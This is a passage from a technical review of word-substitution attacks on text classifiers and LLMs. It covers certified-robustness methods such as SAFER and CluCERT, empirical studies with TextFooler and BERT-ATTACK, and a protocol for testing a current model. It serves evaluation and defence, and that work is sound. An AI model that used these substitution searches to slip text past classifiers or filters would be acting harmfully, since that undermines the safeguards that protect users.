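For the second classifier, the true share of reviews that withstand every listed substitution could be from 0.3% to 35.2%. For the third, it is between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a stronger attack using the same word lists could lower the measured share by less than one percentage point. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over three hours. However, accuracy on the original reviews was 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the classifiers were small and the method did not extend to BERT.

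The program needs a fixed list of replacements before it starts calculating. The 2018 genetic attack could replace the same word repeatedly, and each replacement could change which replacements it allowed for neighbouring words. Jia and colleagues therefore defined every word's replacements from the original text and allowed each word to be replaced at most once.

Huang and colleagues also limit how many words may change, which requires a different starting region. In the three-word example, suppose the original words score 0.6, 0 and 0.1, for a total of 0.9 including the bias. The worst replacements lower the total by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If only two words may change, the lowest possible total is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the label stays positive.

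Listing every pair of changes takes too long in a real text, so the program considers single changes and multiplies each one by the number allowed. For two changes, this gives a lower bound of 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.1, which is below the true minimum but still enough for a certificate. For three changes, the bound is −0.3 and the true minimum is −0.1, so the method is most useful when few words may change. The experiments used shallow convolutional networks on SST-2-style film-review sentences and on AG News, where the tests covered only typing errors.

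### Voting over random substitutions

Randomised smoothing works without analysing the network's internal calculations. Like the voting defences described earlier, it takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of a text. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adds a proof that no listed substitution can overturn a large enough majority.

Each word has a substitution set, which the attacker may use, and a larger perturbation set, from which the program draws random replacements. If the perturbation sets for "clever" and "smart" each contain 100 words and have 95 in common, 95% of the random draws for either word come from the shared words. Replacing "clever" with "smart" can therefore affect the vote only through the other 5%.

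Let o₁, o₂ and so on be the smallest overlap between each word's perturbation set and those of its listed synonyms. The share of votes for any label can then change by at most

q = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ

The condition for a certificate is

p(correct label) − p(runner-up) − 2q > 0

where p is a label's share of the votes. The 2 is there because the correct label could lose q while the runner-up gains q. Suppose a text has three replaceable words with overlaps of 1, 0.95 and 0.9. Then q = 1 − 0.855 = 0.145, and the margin has to exceed 0.29. A vote of 90% to 10% is enough, but 60% to 40% is not.

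This becomes difficult in a long review. With 100 words and an overlap of 0.99 for each, q is 0.63, and the required margin of 1.27 is impossible. Most words therefore need exactly the same perturbation set as their synonyms. Ye and colleagues achieve this by linking synonyms into chains. If a linked group has at most K words, each word's perturbation set is the whole group, and the overlap is 1. In a larger group, each word's set is the K members closest to it.

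The vote is then the same whichever word of a small group the text contains, much as if the classifier gave the whole group one code. With a convolutional classifier on IMDB, the choice of K had these effects:

| K | Accuracy, original texts | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

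Large substitution sets make the votes stable but include words that no longer mean the same as the original. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticises SAFER for this and reports that SAFER's accuracy on original texts fell from 96% to 82% in exchange for some robustness. The paper's own method reached a certified accuracy of 76.5% on IMDB and 90.6% on Yelp.

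The program cannot try every random copy, so it estimates the vote from a sample. Ye and colleagues use 5,000 copies per text and require the observed margin to exceed 2q by a further

2 × √( (log(1/δ) + log(number of labels)) / (2 × 5,000) )

They set δ to 0.01, which makes this allowance 0.046 for two labels. The 1% is the largest chance that sampling error will certify a text that does not meet the condition, not the share of substitutions that succeed. In their IMDB test of 1,250 reviews, about 240 got no certificate with the convolutional classifier. If roughly that many truly fail the condition, sampling would wrongly certify only two or three reviews on average. The proof applies to the exact vote over all random copies, so a deployed system that samples fewer copies may occasionally give a different answer.

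SAFER uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any architecture. Its certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.4% with BERT. On Amazon reviews, which have five labels, it was only 24.9% with a convolutional classifier, but the two interval methods scored lower, at 14.0% and 12.4%. SAFER requires 5,000 classifications per text, which would cost between $2.50 and $5 at Li and Yang's estimate for commercial classifiers.

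### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, bound how steeply a network's outputs can change. Their growth bound matrix M has an entry Mᵢⱼ for each output i and input coordinate j, at least as large as the steepest slope of that output along that coordinate anywhere in the input region. If a substitution shifts the coordinates by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, output i can change by at most

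Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + … + Mᵢₙ|δₙ|

If the slopes are at most 0.5 and 2, and the corresponding shifts are at most 0.2 and 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. If the output is the correct label's lead over the other label, a lead of 0.4 cannot be reversed, but a lead of 0.2 might be.

The paper derives the matrix M for convolutional networks, for LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) and for S4, a model that carries information along a text through a linear memory. Training adds the sum of M's entries to the loss, so the network learns to react less to small changes in its input. The paper also tests this training method with BERT.

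This makes the network less sensitive, but it certifies nothing unless someone uses the bound to check individual texts. The 84.3% that the paper calls "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches with a population of altered texts. The same recurrent classifier scored 76.8% under another attack, PWWS. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under every attack that uses the listed words, so testing one attack cannot establish it.

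Smaller entries in M don't prove robustness either. In the paper's convolutional network, halving the weights and biases of the layer that M describes and doubling the weights of the final layer would halve the entries of M without changing any of the classifier's answers. The fall in the sum of the entries from 10,475 to 4,010 therefore doesn't by itself show how much harder the label became to change.

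Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a bound on curvature, meaning how fast the slopes themselves change. If Tᵢⱼₖ bounds the curvature of output i along coordinates j and k, their limit on the change in output i is

(sum of Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|) + ½ × (sum of Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|)

The first term is already the complete bound from 2025, and the second can only add to it, so the guarantee is no tighter than before, although the paper presents it as tighter. In the example above, curvature bounds of 1 would raise the limit from 0.3 to 0.345. A curvature bound could improve the guarantee if the first term used the slope at the original text instead of the steepest slope anywhere. With the current formula, any benefit has to come from the effect on training.

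S-GBT covers LSTMs and convolutional networks. It is of little use for convolutional networks with the common ReLU activation, whose curvature is zero almost everywhere, so the derivation uses a smoother activation. Its main result is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics. This too is accuracy under PSO, and Bouri and colleagues calculate it only for texts that the classifier already labelled correctly, whereas the 2025 paper describes its sample as random test texts. The last column below makes the S-GBT figures comparable by multiplying them by accuracy on original texts.

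| Classifier and dataset | Growth bound matrix, under PSO | S-GBT, original texts | S-GBT under PSO, as reported | S-GBT under PSO, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| Recurrent, IMDB | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Recurrent, Yahoo! | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

On this calculation, the newer method does worse than the older one in all four cases. Neither paper gives a certified accuracy to compare with those from interval bounds or SAFER.

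### Certificates for large language models

A tester often cannot see the weights of a large language model, which rules out interval and growth bounds. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses voting instead. It was tested with ChatGPT-3.5, an old model by 2026 standards, on SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

1. Ask a language model which words matter most, and drop the others until n words remain.
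2. Make 1,000 copies of the shortened text. In each copy, keep s randomly chosen words and replace the rest with similar words from WordNet and embeddings.
3. Group the copies by their sentence embeddings and keep the largest group, to remove copies whose meaning has drifted.
4. Classify the remaining copies and count the votes.
5. Find the largest number of changed words, d, for which the winning label's margin exceeds 2γΔ, after an allowance for sampling error at a 95% confidence level.

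Δ is the chance that at least one of d changed words is among the s words kept:

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With n = 10, s = 3 and one changed word, Δ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The factor γ is the largest chance that keeping a changed word alters the prediction. Setting γ to 1 is safe, but Wang and colleagues approximate it by the winning label's share of the vote. Suppose the vote is 80% to 20%, a margin of 0.6, and ignore sampling error. With γ = 1, the margin must exceed 0.6, so the program can't certify the prediction against one changed word. With γ = 0.8, the margin only has to exceed 0.48, so it can.

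The approximation assumes that the model's prediction is independent of whether a changed word is among those kept, which nobody has proved. The proof also assumes that two versions of a text become identical once the program has replaced the words on which they differ. But the program looks up synonyms of the word it is replacing, so an attacker who changes that word may also change its replacement. The assumption would hold if the program chose replacements using only the surrounding words.

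The average certified number of changed words was 1.58 on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, compared with 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 for an earlier voting method that hides words without replacing them. These figures count changes to the shortened text and depend on the approximation, so they are better treated as estimates of stability than as proven limits. The same is true of the paper's plots of certified accuracy against the number of changed words.

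### What a certificate cannot cover

A proof covers only the listed substitutions, so a certified accuracy means little without its word lists. If each word's list contains only the word itself, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy and the certificate offers no protection. If each list contains the whole dictionary, a classifier can have certificates only if it gives all texts of the same length the same label, and its certified accuracy on IMDB would be about 50%. The interval method of Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of reviews in their own paper and 79.7% in the SAFER paper, which used different lists.

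When substitution sets contain false synonyms, training for certificates pushes a classifier towards errors. Suppose "dull" and "delightful" are in each other's substitution sets. A classifier that is correct and certified on "a dull comedy" must also call "a delightful comedy" negative, so no classifier can be correct and certified on both reviews.

Real lists contain less extreme cases. In examples from Jia and colleagues, "worst" becomes "toughest", "marred" becomes "tempered" and "incredible" becomes "unthinkable". A long review usually keeps its label after such changes, but "the toughest film of the year" is not clearly a bad review. Jia and colleagues also considered giving linked neighbours a single embedding, but one group would have contained 19,122 of their 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Their interval method avoids this by allowing only direct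 neighbours as replacements, while SAFER reduces the problem by choosing only the closest words in a large group.

CluCERT aims for a guarantee that covers any change to a given number of words, so it has no substitution sets. Changing one word in a news story will seldom change the topic, but changing "three apples" to "four apples" in a mathematical problem usually changes the answer. A sound certificate for one changed word would then prove that the model keeps its original answer, which is wrong for the altered problem.

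Missing synonyms cause the opposite error. In the vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used, 24,389 words had no listed neighbours. The range for such a word is a single point, so a classifier can gain certificates by relying on words that have no listed substitutes. Jia and colleagues deleted words outside the vocabulary from the reviews for this reason, but a classifier can still rely on words inside the vocabulary that have no neighbours.

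SAFER's results suggest how much protection can depend on the list of substitutions. Its certified accuracy with BERT on IMDB was 87.4%, but Bouri and Saoud report an accuracy of 9.5% under TextFooler. That figure probably comes from the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, since several other figures in the table match that benchmark. In that benchmark, the attacker and the defence had different synonym lists, and the defence may have averaged scores instead of counting votes. The certificate would then have covered neither the attacker's words nor the way the system chose its label, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

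A certificate is useful evidence about synonyms only if people have checked the substitution lists in context. Approving each word separately is not enough, because the proof covers every combination of replacements, and ten acceptable replacements can together turn strong praise into faint praise. Limiting the number of changed words, as Huang and colleagues do, reduces this problem, and people can judge a random sample of texts with the maximum number of changes. The tester should publish the certified accuracy together with the lists, the share of words that have no replacement and, for voting methods, the number of copies and the confidence level.

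## Testing large language models used as classifiers

The classifiers in most of these experiments were networks trained on labelled texts for a single task. Many people now classify texts by prompting a general language model, as CluCERT does. For example, *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) asks each model to label the sentiment of a sentence from a film review as 1 for positive or 0 for negative.

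A tester can also substitute words in the instruction, for example by changing "sentiment" to "feeling" while leaving the review unchanged. This needs a separate test because a poorly chosen word in the instruction can affect the classification of every review, not just one. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to describe imaginary alien creatures, tried five rewordings of its instruction and found that the scores changed, as did part of the models' ranking. Classification leaves a model less freedom than creative writing, but a tester should still try several instructions before attributing an error to the text.

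A language model also normally picks each word of its answer at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely words. At a temperature of zero it should always choose the most likely word, but a hosted model can still give different answers to the same prompt. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) therefore asked each question three times at temperature zero and took the majority answer.

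If a service hides the model's probabilities, a tester can estimate them by submitting the same text repeatedly, but 20 runs require 20 times as many queries and give estimates only in steps of five percentage points. A label-only search doesn't need these estimates.

The target model's training data may include the test reviews, as may that of a model used as a judge. If the target model has memorised a review's label, a substitution could lower accuracy by breaking the match with the memorised text, even though the model handles the synonym well. Or the model might still match the altered review to the memorised one, which would hide a real weakness. Testing on texts written after the model's training cutoff avoids both problems.

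Some answers contain no valid label. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of GPT-3.5 on unaltered film-review sentences. Two scored 87.4% and 74.2%, but the third scored 18.9%, far below chance, and often ignored the required answer format. Testers should count such answers separately, because they show nothing about how the model understood the review.

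### Separating chance from wording

Suppose a tester runs the original and altered versions of four reviews ten times each. (The numbers are invented.)

| Review | Original: correct answers | Altered: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 5 |

If these shares are the true probabilities and a tester runs each version only once, the model will classify the original of review B correctly and the altered version incorrectly with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, even though the replacement has no effect. Over all four reviews, the expected number of successful attacks is 0 + 0.16 + 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.46. The model classifies 3.6 of the originals correctly on average, so the attack success rate would be about 41%.

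The control is to run the originals twice and count the same kind of change. Reviews B and D each contribute 0.16, for a total of 0.32, or 9% of 3.6. So about 9 of the 41 points are random variation, and the other 32 are due to the wording.

The repeated runs also help show whether the replacement made a difference for an individual review. If it made none, a gap as large as review C's would occur about once in 8,000 tests. A gap as large as review D's would occur about once in three tests, so ten runs are too few to tell whether the replacement made a difference for that review.

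Searching through many substitutions makes it much more likely that random variation in a model's answers will be mistaken for a successful attack. Suppose a model labels a review correctly in 98% of runs, and replacing words doesn't change that rate. A search that tries 50 altered versions once each has a 1 − 0.98^50 = 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and it would report that version as a success. The tester therefore has to run the chosen text again and count only the new runs.

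Liu and colleagues altered the instruction alone, the text alone, and both together to separate the effects of the two changes. If each change alone lowers accuracy by three points and the two together lower it by about six, the effects are additive. A much larger drop would mean that the model can handle either change but not the combination.

### Fine-tuned, prompted and reasoning models

Otmakhova and colleagues compared three fine-tuned models, including BERT, with three ordinary language models and two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. GPT-4o altered the texts, making one small change in each. Four people per text checked that the change followed the instructions and read fluently. Annotators then labelled the altered texts without knowing the original labels, and the researchers dropped any text that the annotators found neutral or unclear. This is the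 most thorough human check of any study here.

The paper's "concept" category is the closest to synonym substitution, but it is not a pure test of synonyms because it also includes broader and narrower terms, idioms and made-up words, such as "vibble" for "crack". The table shows the share of about 100 texts on which a model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | Contradictions in dialogue | What a pronoun refers to |
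|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 | 4% | 7% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 6% | 10% |

GPT-5 looks steadier than BERT on film reviews, but the difference is only five texts, and on the other two tasks it did no better than BERT. Nobody searched for damaging words here, which probably explains why even BERT's figures are so low. Random synonyms did little harm to RoBERTa either. GPT-5's 1% therefore doesn't show that it would withstand a search.

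The paper concludes that reasoning models are less robust than ordinary language models on some tasks. The settings may partly explain this, because GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at a temperature of 1 and the ordinary language models at 0. When DeepSeek R1 had to find names in a text, its score shifted by at least 8% under every kind of change, including small ones such as adding a linking word. Random variation would produce a similar shift under every change. The paper doesn't report how much the answers varied on unaltered texts, so we can't tell how much of the 8% is random.

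Otmakhova and colleagues also changed the instructions in a benchmark that tests whether a model follows requests, such as writing a set number of paragraphs. Concept changes altered the outcome for roughly 7% to 11% of the requests, depending on the model. In a separate experiment, telling GPT-5 what kind of change the text contained did not consistently improve its performance.

### Whole benchmarks rewritten with synonyms

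The broadest study is *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, February 2026), which tested 23 models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on original and rewritten versions of three benchmarks. One rewrite replaced words with synonyms. The other kept the words but changed the syntax, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. The benchmarks were MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects; SQuAD, which asks for an answer contained in a Wikipedia passage; and AMEGA, which asks for written answers about clinical cases.

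| Benchmark | Average loss, synonyms | Average loss, syntax | Agreement of rankings, synonyms | Agreement of rankings, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 1.25 out of 50 | 0.54 out of 50 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

(The SQuAD losses are in F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words.)

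The loss on MMLU was statistically significant for 22 of the 23 models, but it is less certain that it shows a weakness with synonyms. Llama 3.3, a language model, wrote the replacements under instructions to keep technical terms, and the paper reports no human check. In the paper's own example, the answer to a question about Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the usual name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". Another option changes from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knew the theories might also hesitate over the rewritten names.

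The smaller loss on SQuAD fits this explanation, because the researchers told Llama 3.3 to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. But SQuAD is also an easier task, since the passage contains the answer. Llama 3.3 lost 9.3 points on the MMLU questions it had rewritten, so a model's own substitutions can hurt its performance.

The paper describes rankings on complex tasks as brittle. Its measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means that two or three pairs swapped, and 0.89 means about 14. Several models were within half a point of each other on AMEGA, which has only 135 questions, so a few swaps would be likely even if the wording hadn't changed. The evidence supports caution about rankings of models with close scores, but most pairs kept their order.

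Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models' MMLU scores fell more, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Much of this is probably because weak models start close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so their scores have little room to fall. The 1-billion-parameter Llama, for example, scored 25.7% on the original questions. Larger models don't look more fragile if we divide each loss by how far the model's original score was above 25%. By this measure, the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 both lose about 18%, while Qwen3 loses 24% at 4 billion parameters and 16% at 235 billion.

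### Substitutions found by attacking other models

A tester can also search for word substitutions that fool a cheap classifier, then give the altered texts to an expensive model. Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025) did this in Ukrainian in *Precision vs. Perturbation*. They adapted TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK to the language, attacked three fine-tuned classifiers, and gave GPT-4o a sample of the texts that had fooled those classifiers. Each row below covers 600 texts.

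| Texts | Attack | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, one to five stars | TextFooler | 44.0% | 29.0% |
| Reviews, one to five stars | BERT-ATTACK | 28.8% | 21.0% |
| News headlines, five topics | TextFooler | 61.8% | 61.0% |
| News headlines, five topics | BERT-ATTACK | 62.8% | 52.0% |
| Social-media posts, two labels | TextFooler | 80.0% | 73.1% |
| Social-media posts, two labels | BERT-ATTACK | 72.0% | 64.2% |

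The paper's summary reports losses of 6.9 to 15.0 points, but the smallest loss in its table is 0.8 points, a net change of five texts.

In this study, people checked a sample of the replacements and found only 38% to 51% of TextFooler's and 36% to 42% of BERT-ATTACK's acceptable in grammar and meaning. One altered review praises fresh, aromatic milk where the original praised a cookie. A change of product should not affect the star rating, but a weaker word of praise could reasonably turn five stars into four. GPT-4o also rated fewer than half of the original reviews correctly, so the task or the prompt was causing errors before any attack. The lost accuracy therefore reflects both real errors and changes of meaning, and the study doesn't measure how much comes from each.

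Substitutions borrowed from attacks on other models probably change GPT-4o's labels less often than substitutions found by searching against GPT-4o itself. Guo and colleagues attacked GPT-4o directly and changed its label on most Rotten Tomatoes sentences. However, people often mislabelled the altered sentences too, and a search that allows 50 queries can pick up random errors if the model's answers vary.

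Jahan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a different task, predicting which of two long answers to a question people would prefer. They borrowed the altered text from attacks on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. TextFooler changed ModernBERT's choice in 15.6% of cases, and DeepWordBug, which misspells words, changed it in 25%. GPT-4o's accuracy, originally 69.4%, fell by about 1.8 percentage points with TextFooler (a relative drop of 2.64%) and 7.4 points with DeepWordBug (10.67%).

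The paper takes this as evidence that language models are more vulnerable to misspellings than to synonyms. Part of the difference may come from the attacks themselves, since DeepWordBug was also more successful against ModernBERT. A judge of answer quality also has good reason to mark down misspelled text, as people might. The paper reports no human check of the altered answers, so some of the 7.4 points may not reflect errors.

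GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and these results say little about its successors.

### When the model changes

Liu and colleagues report that a newer version of a model is not always more robust. They tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen on existing collections of altered instructions and texts, which include misspellings as well as word substitutions. They ran each task three times but describe no new human check of the alterations.

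The table gives the accuracy of four versions of GPT-4 at judging whether one sentence follows from another, with three worked examples in the prompt. The figures show why robustness and accuracy need to be reported separately.

| GPT-4 version | Original instruction | Altered instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Second | 83.7% | 82.7% |
| Third | 85.9% | 85.0% |
| Fourth | 68.5% | 65.2% |

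The fourth version scores about 20 points below the third on altered instructions, but it was already 17 points behind on the original instructions. The alteration itself accounts for 3.3 points. Someone who looked only at the last column would mistake a general loss of accuracy for a loss of robustness.

Hosted models can also change during a test. In February 2024, OpenAI began serving a newer version of GPT-3.5 under the same name, and accuracy in Liu and colleagues' weekly tests shifted on several tasks. A tester should request a dated version where the service offers one, and rerun some unaltered texts at the end to check whether the model has changed.

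### Being right every time

The best evidence on late-2026 models concerns consistency rather than synonym substitution. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related prompts. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right across repeated runs and related prompts.

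The drop to 85.8% does not by itself show that the models are sensitive to wording, because most of it could come from a small error rate compounded over four answers. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gives four correct answers in a row 88.5% of the time (0.97^4). The related prompts also differ by more than synonyms, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, which has no part in classifying a film review. A model with 97% accuracy can still fail often enough to give a tester many false successes in a search.

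*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (October 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of wording. It gives 18 to 21 models each question in several wordings, typically seven to ten, and measures separately what share of the questions a model can answer at all and how reliably it answers them. A classifier test could do the same with approved substitutions. A text that the model misclassifies in every wording shows a gap in its ability, while one that it classifies correctly in only some wordings may reveal a problem with particular words.

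No published study appears to have searched for label-changing synonyms against the leading models of late 2026 and had people check the results.

### Why the studies disagree

The results range from almost no effect to changed labels on most texts, largely because the studies chose words for substitution in different ways.

| Study | How the words were chosen | Human check | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
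| Otmakhova and colleagues | One small change per text, no search | Every classification text, for fluency and label | No repeats reported |
| Kostić and colleagues | Synonyms throughout each question, no search | None reported | One, at temperature 0 |
| Mudryi and Ignatenko | Search against three other classifiers | Sample of replacements | No repeats reported |
| Jahan and colleagues | Search against ModernBERT | None reported | Three, majority answer |
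| Liu and colleagues | Existing altered texts and instructions | No new check reported | Three, averaged |

Different results in two studies are weak evidence that the models differ, because the studies may have changed the text in different ways. Replacing one word in a film review, after checking that the meaning stays the same, causes few errors. Rewriting a whole exam question replaces more words and can damage a technical term that the answer depends on. A search selects the replacements that cause the most errors, and without a human check these include some that change the meaning.

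### A test for a current model

1. **Fix what can vary.** Record the model version, temperature and date. Write three instructions that people agree are equivalent.

2. **Choose fresh texts.** Use about 200 texts written after the model's training data ends, and have people approve the replacement words in their sentences.

3. **Measure the background.** Run every original ten times with each instruction. This takes 6,000 queries and shows which texts the model already labels inconsistently.

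4. **Test fixed substitutions first.** Make one approved version of each text without consulting the model, and run it as often as the original. Alternate between the two versions, so that a change in the service affects both equally.

5. **Search separately.** Use a label-only search with a stated query limit. Run each text it finds another 20 times alongside its original, and ignore the answers from the search. Run the same search on copies of the original with no words changed, to see how many false successes chance produces.

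6. **Compare matched pairs.** Average the runs for each text and instruction, then compare the original with the altered version. The 200 texts are the independent cases, not the thousands of runs. If the tester uses majority labels instead, McNemar's test compares how many texts went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right.

7. **Have people label the successes.** Count an error only where they give the altered text its original label. Report invalid answers separately, and give the results for each instruction as well as the average.
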